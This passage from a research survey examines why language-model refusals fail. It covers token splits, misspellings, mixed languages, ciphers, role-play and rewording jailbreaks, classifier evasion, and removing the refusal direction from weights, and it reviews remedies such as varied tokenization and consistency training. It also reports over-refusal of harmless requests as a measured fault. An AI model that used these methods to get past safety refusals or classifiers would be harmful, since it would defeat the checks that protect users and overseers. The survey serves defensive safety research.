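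The unfamiliar-form explanation is usually called mismatched generalization. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) traces the idea to a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei and colleagues, which described two ways that safety training fails. One is competing objectives, in which a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by telling it to begin with a particular phrase. The other is mismatched generalization, as in attacks that use ciphers.

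Mismatched generalization fits many results, partly because it is easy to call an input unfamiliar after a model has failed on it. To test this explanation, researchers need to measure familiarity separately from the model's failures. Li and colleagues did this by searching safety datasets for fragmented prompts, and they found none.

More than one explanation can be true of the same failure. For example, a non-canonical tokenization changes the tokens and is also a form of input that safety training did not cover. The table shows which result would distinguish between each pair of explanations.

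| Pair of explanations | Result that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Token cues or unfamiliar form | If a byte-level model also stops refusing misspelt requests, unfamiliar form is more likely. |
| Token cues or changed meaning | If refusal weakens when the same string has different tokens and the model still sees the harm, token cues are more likely. |
| Token cues or pretraining habit | If refusal weakens when the request keeps its tokens and only the text after it changes, habit is more likely. |
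| Unfamiliar form or changed meaning | If refusal weakens for a softer rewording in ordinary prose, changed meaning is more likely. |
| Unfamiliar form or pretraining habit | If two equally rare openings of a reply have opposite effects, habit is more likely. |
| Changed meaning or pretraining habit | If the model still rates the request as harmful but answers it, habit is more likely. |

Earlier experiments are close to some of these tests. Geh and colleagues' attacks changed only how the text was split into tokens, so their effect is hard to explain by meaning unless the new split also made the request harder to understand. Adding a single space to the end of a template didn't change the request's tokens, so token cues inside the request can't explain the space's effect. The two versions of "Okay" that Wang and colleagues tried had opposite effects on refusal in one model, as we would expect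 if habit were the cause.

### Refusals that change with ordinary wording

If refusal depended only on unusual tokens or odd formatting, it should be stable across ordinary paraphrases. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* with 2,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from three existing collections. They generated five rewordings of each request and kept those that passed checks on meaning, wording and safety. They then sent about 10,000 prompts to nine models and used phrase matching to find refusals.

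For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning. They scored each pair by how differently the model processed the two prompts:

score = 0.4 × token difference + 0.1 × probability difference + 0.5 × perplexity difference

They called a refusal confused if its average score was at least 0.75. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals counted as confused |
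|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts but had very different confusion rates. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses is a poor indicator of how consistently it refuses.

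However, the score is an odd measure of inconsistency. Accepting one prompt and refusing a nearly identical one would be the clearest contradiction, but the pair would get a low score because the two prompts would have nearly identical tokens, probabilities and perplexity. The check on meaning was also loose, requiring a similarity of only 0.60 out of 1, so some pairs may have been different requests. A simpler measure would be how often a model accepts one version of a request and refuses another.

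Heverin's rewordings of refused harmful requests are more direct evidence, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered some of them. The rewordings were ordinary English with canonical tokens, so refusal can fail without unusual token splits. But rewording changes some words and their tokens, so refusal could still depend on particular common words.

### Two languages in one request

Mixing languages weakens refusal even when the words have their standard spelling. Aswal and Jaiswal found this for Hindi and English, and *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* tested ten languages, each mixed with English. In each mix, the non-English language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the words. One set of requests involved harms recognised everywhere, such as extremism, and the other involved local issues, such as caste discrimination. GPT-4o judged whether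 the responses were harmful. The table shows averages over the ten languages.

| Model | General harms, English → mixed | Local harms, English → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 9.2% → 67.6% | 36.6% → 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% → 49.1% | 74.8% → 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% → 72.1% | 74.2% → 84.7% |

The large increases fit the unfamiliar-form explanation, because each word can be common on its own while the mixture is rare in safety training. They don't rule out token cues, since a translated word has different tokens from the English one. Hindi and Bengali words in Latin letters may also split into unusual pieces. Such splits are less of a problem for German, which normally uses Latin letters and is common online, yet Phi-4B's rate rose from 8.1% to 84.3% when the requests mixed German and English.

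The researchers then tested whether the most toxic words were responsible. They measured each word's contribution by removing it and recording how much an automatic toxicity score fell. They translated only selected words of an English request and asked the model to answer in a mixture of languages.

Translating the most toxic words in a request led to fewer harmful answers than translating less toxic words. The opposite should have happened if refusal depended on the tokens of toxic words. In Mistral 7B, fully mixed Bengali requests had a harmful response rate of 64%, but the rate was 28% when the researchers translated the most toxic word and 18% when they translated the two most toxic. For Spanish, the corresponding rates were 76%, 51% and 39%. Translating less toxic words instead gave an average of 64% to 65% across the languages, closer to the 72% for fully mixed requests. The researchers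 conclude that the context around toxic words matters more to refusal than the toxic words themselves.

A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction to answer in two languages caused most of the increase over plain English. The rate for less toxic words stayed about the same whether the researchers translated one word or five, so translating them may have had little effect. Translating the toxic words may have lowered the rate by making the request less harmful or harder to follow. In one example, the researchers replaced "psychopaths" and "avoid" with Bengali words, and the model's answer was about people who are "mad or insane". Testing an English request with the same instruction and no translated words would show how much the instruction contributed.

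### Encrypted text

A cipher changes almost every token in a text. A Caesar cipher, for example, shifts each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "sun" into "vxq". If a model still refuses when a harmful text is encoded this way, its refusal can't depend only on the prompt containing the text's usual tokens.

Maskey and colleagues asked five models to decipher harmless texts and harmful instructions, without asking them to carry out the instructions. The table shows how often two of the models recovered the exact text and how similar their output was to the original, where 1 means identical.

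| Model and code | Exact text, harmless → harmful | Similarity, harmless → harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Caesar | 99% → 64% | 1.00 → 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse | 95% → 61% | 1.00 → 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Atbash | 90% → 58% | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 90% → 76% | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, Morse | 86% → 86% | 1.00 → 0.98 |

Claude's exact matches and similarity both fell for harmful texts in Caesar and Morse, which suggests that it refused about a third of them. For Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, the similarity stayed high, so Claude probably deciphered most of the harmful texts with small mistakes. GPT-4o seems to have refused very few harmful texts.

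Claude's apparent refusals suggest that a model can detect harm without the usual tokens in the prompt. But the prompts told the models to work step by step, so Claude may have written out some of the harmful words before refusing. Its own output would then have contained the usual tokens.

These results concern only deciphering, which Maskey and colleagues do not consider harmful in itself. The researchers also describe earlier attacks that hid requests in codes and got harmful answers from GPT models up to 88% of the time. Together, the results fit mismatched generalization, in which models learned some codes in pretraining but their refusals only partly cover them.

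Ciphers are still an imperfect test, because they change both how familiar a text is and how it splits into tokens. All five models failed on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare in pretraining data and produces 7.93 times as many tokens as the original text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that models understand unusual text better when the tokenizer handles it well. The tokenizer can therefore affect whether a model can read a coded request, even if it is not the reason the model fails to refuse.

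### Single words that trigger refusal

Other evidence supports a version of the token-cue explanation in which refusal depends on familiar words. *XSTest* and *OKTest* contain harmless questions with words such as "kill" or "shoot". A model that refuses them is probably responding to the words rather than the request.

*Refuse without Refusal* measured this problem when it compared training replies that only explain the harm with replies that begin with a fixed refusal statement. The researchers trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests.

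| Llama 3.1 8B, share answered | Statement and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions in XSTest | 39% | 71% |
| Harmless questions in OKTest | 41% | 60% |
| Harmful requests in AdvBench | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct | 2% | 6% |

Removing the fixed statement made the model much better at answering harmless questions but slightly less safe on one of the two harmful sets. Explanations that named the requested action helped even more, raising the share of XSTest questions answered to 80%.

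The researchers also estimated which words most influenced the first token of the reply to each of 153 harmless questions. They sorted these words by hand into risky words, words with little meaning, and words that expressed what the user wanted. In the model trained with the fixed statement, the most influential words were risky or had little meaning for 136 of the questions. In the model trained only on explanations, they expressed what the user wanted for 150.

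A further experiment provides causal evidence. The researchers chose five words and trained a separate model for each. Each model learned to give the fixed refusal statement only for harmful requests containing its word, about 51 of the 256, and to give just an explanation for the rest. They then tested every model on 50 harmless questions for each word. For each word, the table compares the model trained on it with the average of the other four.

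| Word in the harmless question | Answered by the model trained on that word | Average for the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| drug | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 72% | 88.5% |

All five differences are in the expected direction, but each is only three to eight questions. A few dozen examples can apparently link a stock refusal to a single word, but the link was not perfectly specific. A model trained only on explanations answered 60% of the questions about money, while all four models trained on other words answered only 42%.

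The experiment did not alter any spelling or tokens, so it does not show whether breaking up the word would break its link to refusal. The model could have linked refusal to the word's usual token or to a representation of the word that it can also rebuild from other pieces. Kaplan and colleagues found that models often rebuild words in this way. One could test this by splitting "shoot" into different tokens and checking whether the extra refusals disappear.

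Training that makes a model rely more on surface words did not make the models much easier to attack on four collections of adversarial requests. With the fixed statement, the Llama model answered 21% of the requests, compared with 20% without it. The Mistral model answered 16% and 15%. These collections mostly vary the wording and framing of requests, so they provide little evidence about misspellings or unusual tokens.

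### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look inside the model to find out whether it missed the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. Much of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the template tokens after the request and computed

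r = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

The vector r points from the harmless average towards the harmful one. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), then r is (2, 0). The averages differ only in the first number, so removing this direction from an activation sets its first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

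The researchers computed such a vector for each layer and template position and kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing its direction from all of a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests it normally refused. Adding the vector made it refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

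In at least one model, instructions in the prompt can prevent many harmful answers even without this direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 2 7B's weights, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one.

A misspelling, an emoji or a mixture of languages might each weaken refusal by reducing activity along the refusal direction, though in different ways. All four explanations predict a weak refusal signal, so finding one does not identify the cause, and the model's recognition of harm is more informative.

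### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a separate refusal signal at the end of the template. Most jailbreak prompts had weak refusal signals, but some still had strong harmfulness signals. When used as a detector on requests that relied on persuasion, the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The paper also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal.

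Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the two signals are most similar in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and separate in the late ones. They measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character (DAN) | remains | suppressed |
| Rewording the request (PAIR) | suppressed | remains |
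| Hiding the request in computer code (CodeAttack) | suppressed | suppressed |

The role-play result is the clearest case of a model that detects harm but doesn't refuse. Rewording seems to work by changing how the model represents the meaning of the request. But the refusal signal strangely remained active while the model complied, even though adding such a signal made models refuse in the earlier experiments. The signal may have been too weak in these cases, or it may not control refusal in the late layer the researchers examined.

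Chua and colleagues also measured the harmfulness signal while the model was writing, by averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The signal returned strongly in the role-play and rewording cases. It was weaker for requests hidden in code but still distinct from the signal in harmless replies. They conclude that the model recognises what it is writing too late to stop. However, they defined the signal by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may partly detect the subject or vocabulary of the reply.

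They then trained models to activate both signals for harmful requests. For each one, the training reduced the penalty

penalty = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

where h and r measure the harmfulness and refusal signals and m is a target. If m were 0.5, a request with a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4, or 0.4. Harmless requests had a penalty for activating either signal, and a similar rule applied to the replies. The training lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks to less than a quarter of its original value in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, without increasing over-refusal.

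The method is meant to couple recognition and refusal, but its formula rewards each one separately, with no direct link between them. The training also included ordinary examples of refusal. The improvement is consistent with a missing link between recognition and refusal, but strengthening refusal on harmful requests could have had a similar effect.

None of these jailbreaks used misspellings or unusual splits of the same text. The closest evidence is Aswal and Jaiswal's finding that Llama represented harmful misspelt requests much like English ones in its middle layers but still answered many of them. If that is typical, the main problem would be how the model learned to turn recognition of harm into refusal, rather than a change in meaning. Splitting words into unusual tokens could still contribute. The model's representation of a word rebuilt from pieces might contain enough information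 for a probe to detect harm, but differ slightly from the representation that triggers refusal.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

The most direct way to test the tokenizer's role is to change only the tokenizer. *TokSuite* provides 14 models that each use a different existing tokenizer but have the same architecture, data sources and starting values for any tokens they share. Each model has about a billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

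One of them, ByT5, uses bytes instead of learned word pieces. Its vocabulary has only 259 entries, so a familiar word can't break into unfamiliar pieces, which is the main problem with the other tokenizers. A plain string also has only one possible byte sequence, so the model can't receive a non-canonical tokenization of it.

The researchers tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and on altered versions of them. They measured the loss as

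drop = (original accuracy − altered accuracy) / original accuracy

so a fall from 80% to 68% is a drop of 15%. The table shows some of the results. "Noise" includes typos, irregular spacing and characters that a scanner has misread. "Styled characters" are special versions of letters, such as letters inside circles. The last column also includes other changes and languages.

| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Styled characters | Average of all categories |
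|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 54% | 27% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 53% | 24% |

The byte-level model handled spelling and grammar errors better than any other, which supports the idea that fragmentation causes some of the damage. But it lost 14% with English noise, almost as much as the average model. If fragmented words were the main reason noise lowers performance, reading bytes should have helped much more. Unfamiliar text is evidently difficult even without learned word pieces, at least for a small model.

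XGLM did well on styled characters because its tokenizer converts them to ordinary letters before splitting the text. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop in accuracy. The researchers suggest this is because it represents words more consistently, for example by using the same token whether or not a space comes before the word. But TokenMonster also started with lower accuracy, so its score on multiple-choice questions could fall less before reaching the level of guessing.

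The researchers conclude that the tokenizer affects robustness more than model size does. With the Llama tokenizer, the average drop was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. Among the 14 tokenizers, the average drop was 17% for TokenMonster and between 22% and 27% for the others. Both effects are therefore fairly small for most of the models.

None of these results measures refusal, because the models have only been pretrained and have no safety training that could fail. The researchers leave tests of instruction following to future work. Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring refusal, as the lone space example showed. No published study appears to have compared refusal in chat models that differ only in their tokenizer.

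*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) describes a way to evade safety classifiers by manipulating tokens. According to TechRadar's *This cyberattack lets hackers crack AI models*, the attack particularly affects models whose tokenizers use BPE or a similar method, WordPiece.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The *TokSuite* models could be the starting point for a test of refusal. A researcher could take the byte-level model and several of the others and proceed as follows:

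1. Fine-tune every model on the same conversations and safety examples, all with ordinary spelling, until they refuse plain harmful requests about equally often.
2. Prepare harmful requests and similar harmless ones in several forms: plain, misspelt, and reworded in ordinary but gentler prose. For the models with word pieces, also split the plain text into different tokens.
3. Repeat the plain requests with different characters just before the reply, some that usually precede helpful text in the pretraining data and some, equally rare, that usually precede something else.
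4. Ask each model to restate every request, to check that it understood.
5. Measure the harmfulness signal at the end of the request, and have a judge rate the content of each reply.

If token cues are the main cause, misspelling should weaken refusal much more in the models that use word pieces than in the byte-level model, because one wrong letter changes only a byte or two of the byte-level model's input. If the cause is unfamiliar input, the byte-level model should fail about as often as the others. If the cause is a change in meaning, failures should occur mainly where the harmfulness signal has dropped, including for gentle rewordings with no unusual tokens. If the cause is habit, the characters before the reply should matter most, and their effects should match what usually comes after them in the pretraining data.

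The byte-level model is also good for testing the effect of a lone space. Its tokenizer always makes a space a separate token, and the first letter of the next word is the same token with or without the space. If the effect on Vicuna came from how its tokenizer attaches spaces to words, a space before the reply should have little effect on the byte-level model.

The harmless requests are necessary because a model that refuses all confusing input would otherwise look safe. The main obstacle is model size. Models with a billion parameters may not understand enough of the altered requests, and the seven-billion-parameter model in *TokSuite* exists only with the Llama tokenizer. A convincing experiment would therefore probably require training at least one larger byte-level model from scratch.

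## Can training on varied tokenizations close the gaps?

A byte-level model has no alternative tokenizations, but developers would have to train it from scratch. Stochastic tokenization takes less compute because it keeps the existing tokenizer and trains the model on many random splits of each text. Models trained this way answer ordinary questions much more reliably when text is split in unusual ways. Similar methods have worked less well for restoring refusals of harmful requests, because the retrained models often refuse harmless requests too.

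Ideally, training would produce what *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* calls tokenization invariance, meaning that f(t₁) = f(t₂) for a model f and any two tokenizations t₁ and t₂ of the same string. An invariant model that refused a harmful request with canonical tokens would also refuse it under every other split. Current models are already partly invariant, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* reports one small benefit of the remaining sensitivity. A different split can lead a model to a different working solution to a programming problem. Ordinary random sampling produces such variety at least as efficiently, so an invariant model would lose little.

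### Splitting training text at random

*BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced BPE-dropout as a training method, though other researchers have used it to test models. At each step, the tokenizer lists the possible merges, drops each one with probability p, and makes the highest-ranked merge left. For example, the toy tokenizer from earlier normally splits "lower" into low and er·, but if it skips the merge of lo and w, it returns lo, w, er·. Setting p to 0 gives the canonical tokenization, and setting it to 1 makes every character its own token. The paper usually used p = 0.1 during training and p = 0 afterwards.

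The value of p only loosely controls how much the tokenization changes. Steger and colleagues ran BPE-dropout 50,000 times on one sentence. With p = 0.1, it made an average of 0.75 extra splits. With p = 0.5, the average was 22.4, but individual runs ranged from 6 to 44.

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, proposed a simpler method that starts from the finished tokenization:

1. Tokenize the text normally.
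2. Pick one token at random.
3. If two smaller tokens in the vocabulary spell the same text, replace the token with that pair, choosing at random if there are several such pairs. Otherwise, leave it alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, equal to a chosen fraction α of the original number of tokens.

For a text of 200 tokens and α = 0.1, the program attempts 20 splits. Each successful split adds one token, so the text grows by at most 10%. With α = 1, the text could double in length, which would increase the compute needed for training accordingly. The finished model uses the normal tokenizer, so running it takes no extra compute.

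Sims and colleagues list two practical problems with BPE-dropout: it has to tokenize the text from scratch each time, and it can produce tokens missing from the model's vocabulary. StochasTok uses only existing tokens, so developers can also apply it to a pretrained model.

In one experiment, Sims and colleagues taught small models to add numbers, then tested them on problems split into tokens in different ways. A model trained with one character per token solved nearly all problems in that form and almost none in any other. A model trained with StochasTok solved nearly all of them in its own form and in three others unseen in training. Training on varied tokens, rather than just small ones, evidently taught the model to handle new splits. However, addition is a narrow task, and the models had only about 50 million parameters.

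### The splits that StochasTok favours and misses

Steger and colleagues found two flaws in StochasTok. It produces some splits more often than others, and it can never produce certain others. Both flaws appear with a made-up vocabulary that contains each individual letter and the tokens te, ea, po, tea, pot, apo and teapot. With this vocabulary, the word "teapot" can be split into three tokens in four ways.

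| Split | Chance with StochasTok | Chance with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| tea, po, t | 50% | 25% |
| t, ea, pot | 25% | 25% |
| te, a, pot | 25% | 25% |
| te, apo, t | 0% | 25% |

StochasTok has to start by splitting "teapot" into tea and pot, the only pair available. It then splits one of the two, chosen with equal probability. Pot can be split only one way, so that result has a 50% probability, while the two ways to split tea share the other 50%. StochasTok can't produce te, apo, t because its last step would have to split either "teapo" or "apot", and neither is a token. Steger and colleagues give the example of "revolution", which StochasTok can't split into re, vol, ution if the vocabulary lacks both "revol" and "volution".

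They designed two replacements. STOCHASTOK-UNI first decides how many times to split each token, with the same probabilities as StochasTok, and then chooses uniformly among the possible results. It would give each row of the table a 25% chance. UNIFORM-K chooses uniformly among all tokenizations of the whole text at a given tokenization distance, so its tokens can cross the canonical boundaries. If the tokenizer normally split "teapots" into teapot and s, and ts were also in the vocabulary, UNIFORM-K could return tea, po, ts. STOCHASTOK-UNI could not return this, because it splits each canonical token separately.

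Both methods take more computation than StochasTok. STOCHASTOK-UNI lists every possible split of a token, which is feasible only because single tokens are short. UNIFORM-K stores the splits of a whole text in a compact diagram, and the computation this takes can grow with the square of the text's length.

### Accuracy after training on varied splits

Steger and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Language Game, a set of spelling questions. A typical question is which of four words has the most of a particular letter.

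Varied splits in pretraining alone gave a 50-million-parameter model only mild protection against unusual tokens and made it worse at predicting normal text. With α = 0.5, its perplexity on canonical text rose from 29.8 to 53.1. On an easy science test, its accuracy rose from 27.2% to 31.2% with StochasTok's splits but fell from 37.8% to 33.0% with canonical tokens. Sims and colleagues reported no loss on standard tests, but their default α was 0.1, so the harm may depend on how heavily the training text is split.

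Some extra training loss is unavoidable if the model has to predict the random splits as well as the text. According to *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, if a text has N equally likely tokenizations, its average training loss is at least log N. The toy word "lower" has nine, so its minimum loss is log 9, or about 2.2, even if the model predicts the word with certainty. Developers can avoid this extra loss in fine-tuning by randomly splitting only the questions and keeping the answers canonical.

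Fine-tuning also worked much better. Steger and colleagues trained a normally pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, using ten random tokenizations of each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones called an adapter. The table shows the model's accuracy with canonical tokens and how many percentage points it gained or lost on test tokenizations chosen uniformly at random.

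| Training method | α | Canonical tokens | Change with random tokenizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0% | −0.3 |
| STOCHASTOK-UNI | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| STOCHASTOK-UNI | 1 | 95.0% | +1.4 |
| UNIFORM-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| UNIFORM-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |

Training on varied splits removed most of the performance loss and barely reduced performance with canonical tokens. Uniform sampling helped most when training included few splits. The gains in the last column probably reflect the choice of task, because smaller tokens make the letters in a word easier to identify. Zheng and colleagues found the same when they asked a model to count letters.

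The differences between methods were larger when an automated search chose the most damaging tokenizations. The canonically trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the search selects splits that favour a wrong answer. A model trained with UNIFORM-K scored 69.6%, about 25 points below its normal score. BPE-dropout also helped, though the more uniform methods generally did as well or better.

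Steger and colleagues then tested why their methods did better than StochasTok. They gave StochasTok more splits without making it uniform, and separately made it uniform without adding splits. Against stronger searches, only the extra splits helped significantly. Covering more tokenizations in training therefore seems to matter more than making them equally likely.

In-context learning, where a model learns from solved examples in its prompt, gave some protection without any training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model saw ten solved spelling questions before the real one. When the examples had canonical tokens, randomly tokenizing the real question lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 70.3%. When the examples used StochasTok's splits, accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 81.8%. Against a search for tokenizations that cause errors, five such examples raised accuracy from 18.8% to 50.4%. The model's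 weights did not change, so it must already have been able to read many of these splits. The benefit was usually much smaller on general knowledge and common-sense questions.

### A limit on how far the output can move

Steger and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much a change of tokens can change the output of a simplified model with one layer:

γ = √2 × ‖W‖ × (d / (d − 1))² × C₁ × C₂ × √k

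Here k is the number of tokens that differ, d is the length of the model's vectors, and ‖W‖ measures how strongly the embedding matrix can magnify a change. C₁ and C₂ depend on the other weights. The proof first shows that changing k tokens moves the model's input by at most ‖W‖ × √(2k), then that the attention and feedforward calculations can magnify that movement only by a limited factor. Since the overall limit is proportional to √k, changing four times as many tokens doubles it.

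The formula doesn't include the training method, so it can't show by itself that training on varied splits makes a model more robust. Such training could do so by producing weights that magnify changes less. In support of this, Steger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on varied splits brought a word's internal representations under different tokenizations closer together, especially in later layers. The proof also assumes that each change replaces a token in place. Splitting a token shifts every later token by one position, so the limit does not strictly cover the changes in their experiments.

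### Why these results may not carry over to refusal

These tests all measure whether a model correctly answers harmless questions. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering. They also fine-tuned models on the same kinds of question that appeared in the test. They did not try the equivalent for refusal, which would be safety training on both harmful and harmless requests, tokenized in varied ways.

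Training on varied tokenizations could make a model less safe if it restores only the model's ability to understand unusually tokenized text, because the model would then give more useful answers to any harmful requests it fails to refuse.

Random splits also leave the spelling unchanged, so they don't directly prepare a model for misspelt requests. Steger and colleagues tested their small pretrained model on the *TokSuite* questions with canonical tokens. Training on varied splits raised its accuracy on words with keyboard typos from 29% to 41%, but lowered it on questions worded like web searches from 35% to 24%. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. Each category has only about 40 questions, so the individual changes could be due to chance.

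### Retraining models on fragmented requests

Li and colleagues tested a more direct remedy for edits that break up sensitive words. They found no fragmented prompts in three public safety datasets, so they added some to the training of the five models they had attacked. They compared 68 conditions involving 55 trained versions of the models.

Some of these versions used DPO, the preference-training method. Li and colleagues looked for a setup that kept working when they changed the pool of training prompts or the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They found none in the three model families for which they had ruled out pool size as an explanation. If they had used only one seed and one pool, they might have mistaken a lucky run for a solution.

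Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts stopped the attacks in three of the five families, but the models in all three also refused harmless prompts more often. Li and colleagues call this global collapse and distinguish it from selective repair, in which a model learns to refuse only harmful prompts.

The attack success rate doesn't show whether a retrained model can tell harmful fragmented requests from harmless ones. Suppose two retrained models each refuse 95 of 100 fragmented harmful requests. The first still answers 90 of 100 fragmented harmless requests, while the second answers only 20. Both have an attack success rate of 5%, but only the first has learned to tell the two kinds of request apart. Li and colleagues propose a paired diagnostic called Conv-Benign to detect this difference, on the principle that a result for harmful prompts means little without a matching one for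 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts should be as fragmented as the harmful ones. Otherwise, a model that refused everything with a spelling mistake could pass.

Li and colleagues describe Conv-Benign only as a candidate, and they limit their conclusion about training to the rank-16 LoRA adapters they used. These adapters can make only a restricted kind of change to the model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter builds its change from two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Refusing fragmented requests selectively may need a larger change than such an adapter can make.

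However, Steger and colleagues made their Llama model's answers to spelling questions robust with small adapters, of rank 8. Learning to judge harm from broken words may be harder. Full fine-tuning on the same prompts would show whether the size of the adapter was the obstacle.

Even when this training works, it might protect a model only against the kinds of change it included. For example, the copy of Vicuna that Lin and colleagues trained with an added space remained vulnerable to other punctuation.

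### Training for consistent behaviour

Consistency training uses a model's own behaviour as the standard. The model first replies to a plain prompt, and developers then train it to behave the same way when the prompt contains an irrelevant change. In the version called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the training reduces

loss = −Σ log P(y | x)

where y is the original model's reply to the plain prompt and the sum runs over the altered versions x, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out. If the model gives y a probability of 0.5 after one altered prompt and 0.25 after another, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39, or about 2.1. It would fall to zero if the model were certain to give the same reply to both.

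In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which makes the model's activations, rather than its replies, similar for the two prompts. They hid harmful requests in role-play, extra text or long lists of harmless requests. They trained only on the 830 to 1,330 cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

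| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the harmful sets, BCT lowered the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse substantially more harmless prompts, while ACT hardly changed how often the model refused them. These 191 harmless prompts all resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal would be less common in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues did not train on any harmless prompts. They expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal but did not test this.

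Aswal and Jaiswal trained Llama to respond to misspelt requests as it does to the same requests in plain English, which restored many refusals. This result is consistent with the advantage of matching replies instead of activations.

Irpan and colleagues changed the text around a request but not how the request itself was tokenized. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* asks whether consistency training on different tokenizations could protect refusal, but it has no results yet, and no published study appears to have tried it. The training data would be easy to produce, because a program can split the same text in many ways and the right response stays the same. Developers could also include retokenized harmless requests, with the model's usual helpful answers as targets, which might prevent the over-refusal that Li and colleagues found.

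BCT would need no changes. ACT would be harder to apply, because two tokenizations of a request usually have different numbers of tokens, so their activations don't line up. Irpan and colleagues compare activations only over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. For two splits of the same request, these would include the part of the chat template just before the reply. Leong and colleagues found that models draw much of the information for refusal from that part, so training only on the shared tokens might still be useful.

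Consistency training copies a model's existing behaviour, so if the model answers a harmful request in its plain form, the training would teach it to answer every altered form too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model had originally refused. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

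### Safety data in pretraining

Geh and colleagues suggested teaching safety during pretraining, when a model also learns to understand unusual splits. Methods for doing this already exist, although their designers had other goals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web text so that it explains the dangers instead of spreading the content, producing more than 100 billion tokens of new training text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when such data enters pretraining and measured the attack success rate after instruction tuning. One method it describes turns the most harmful documents into conversations in which the assistant declines a request, briefly explains why and sometimes offers a safer alternative.

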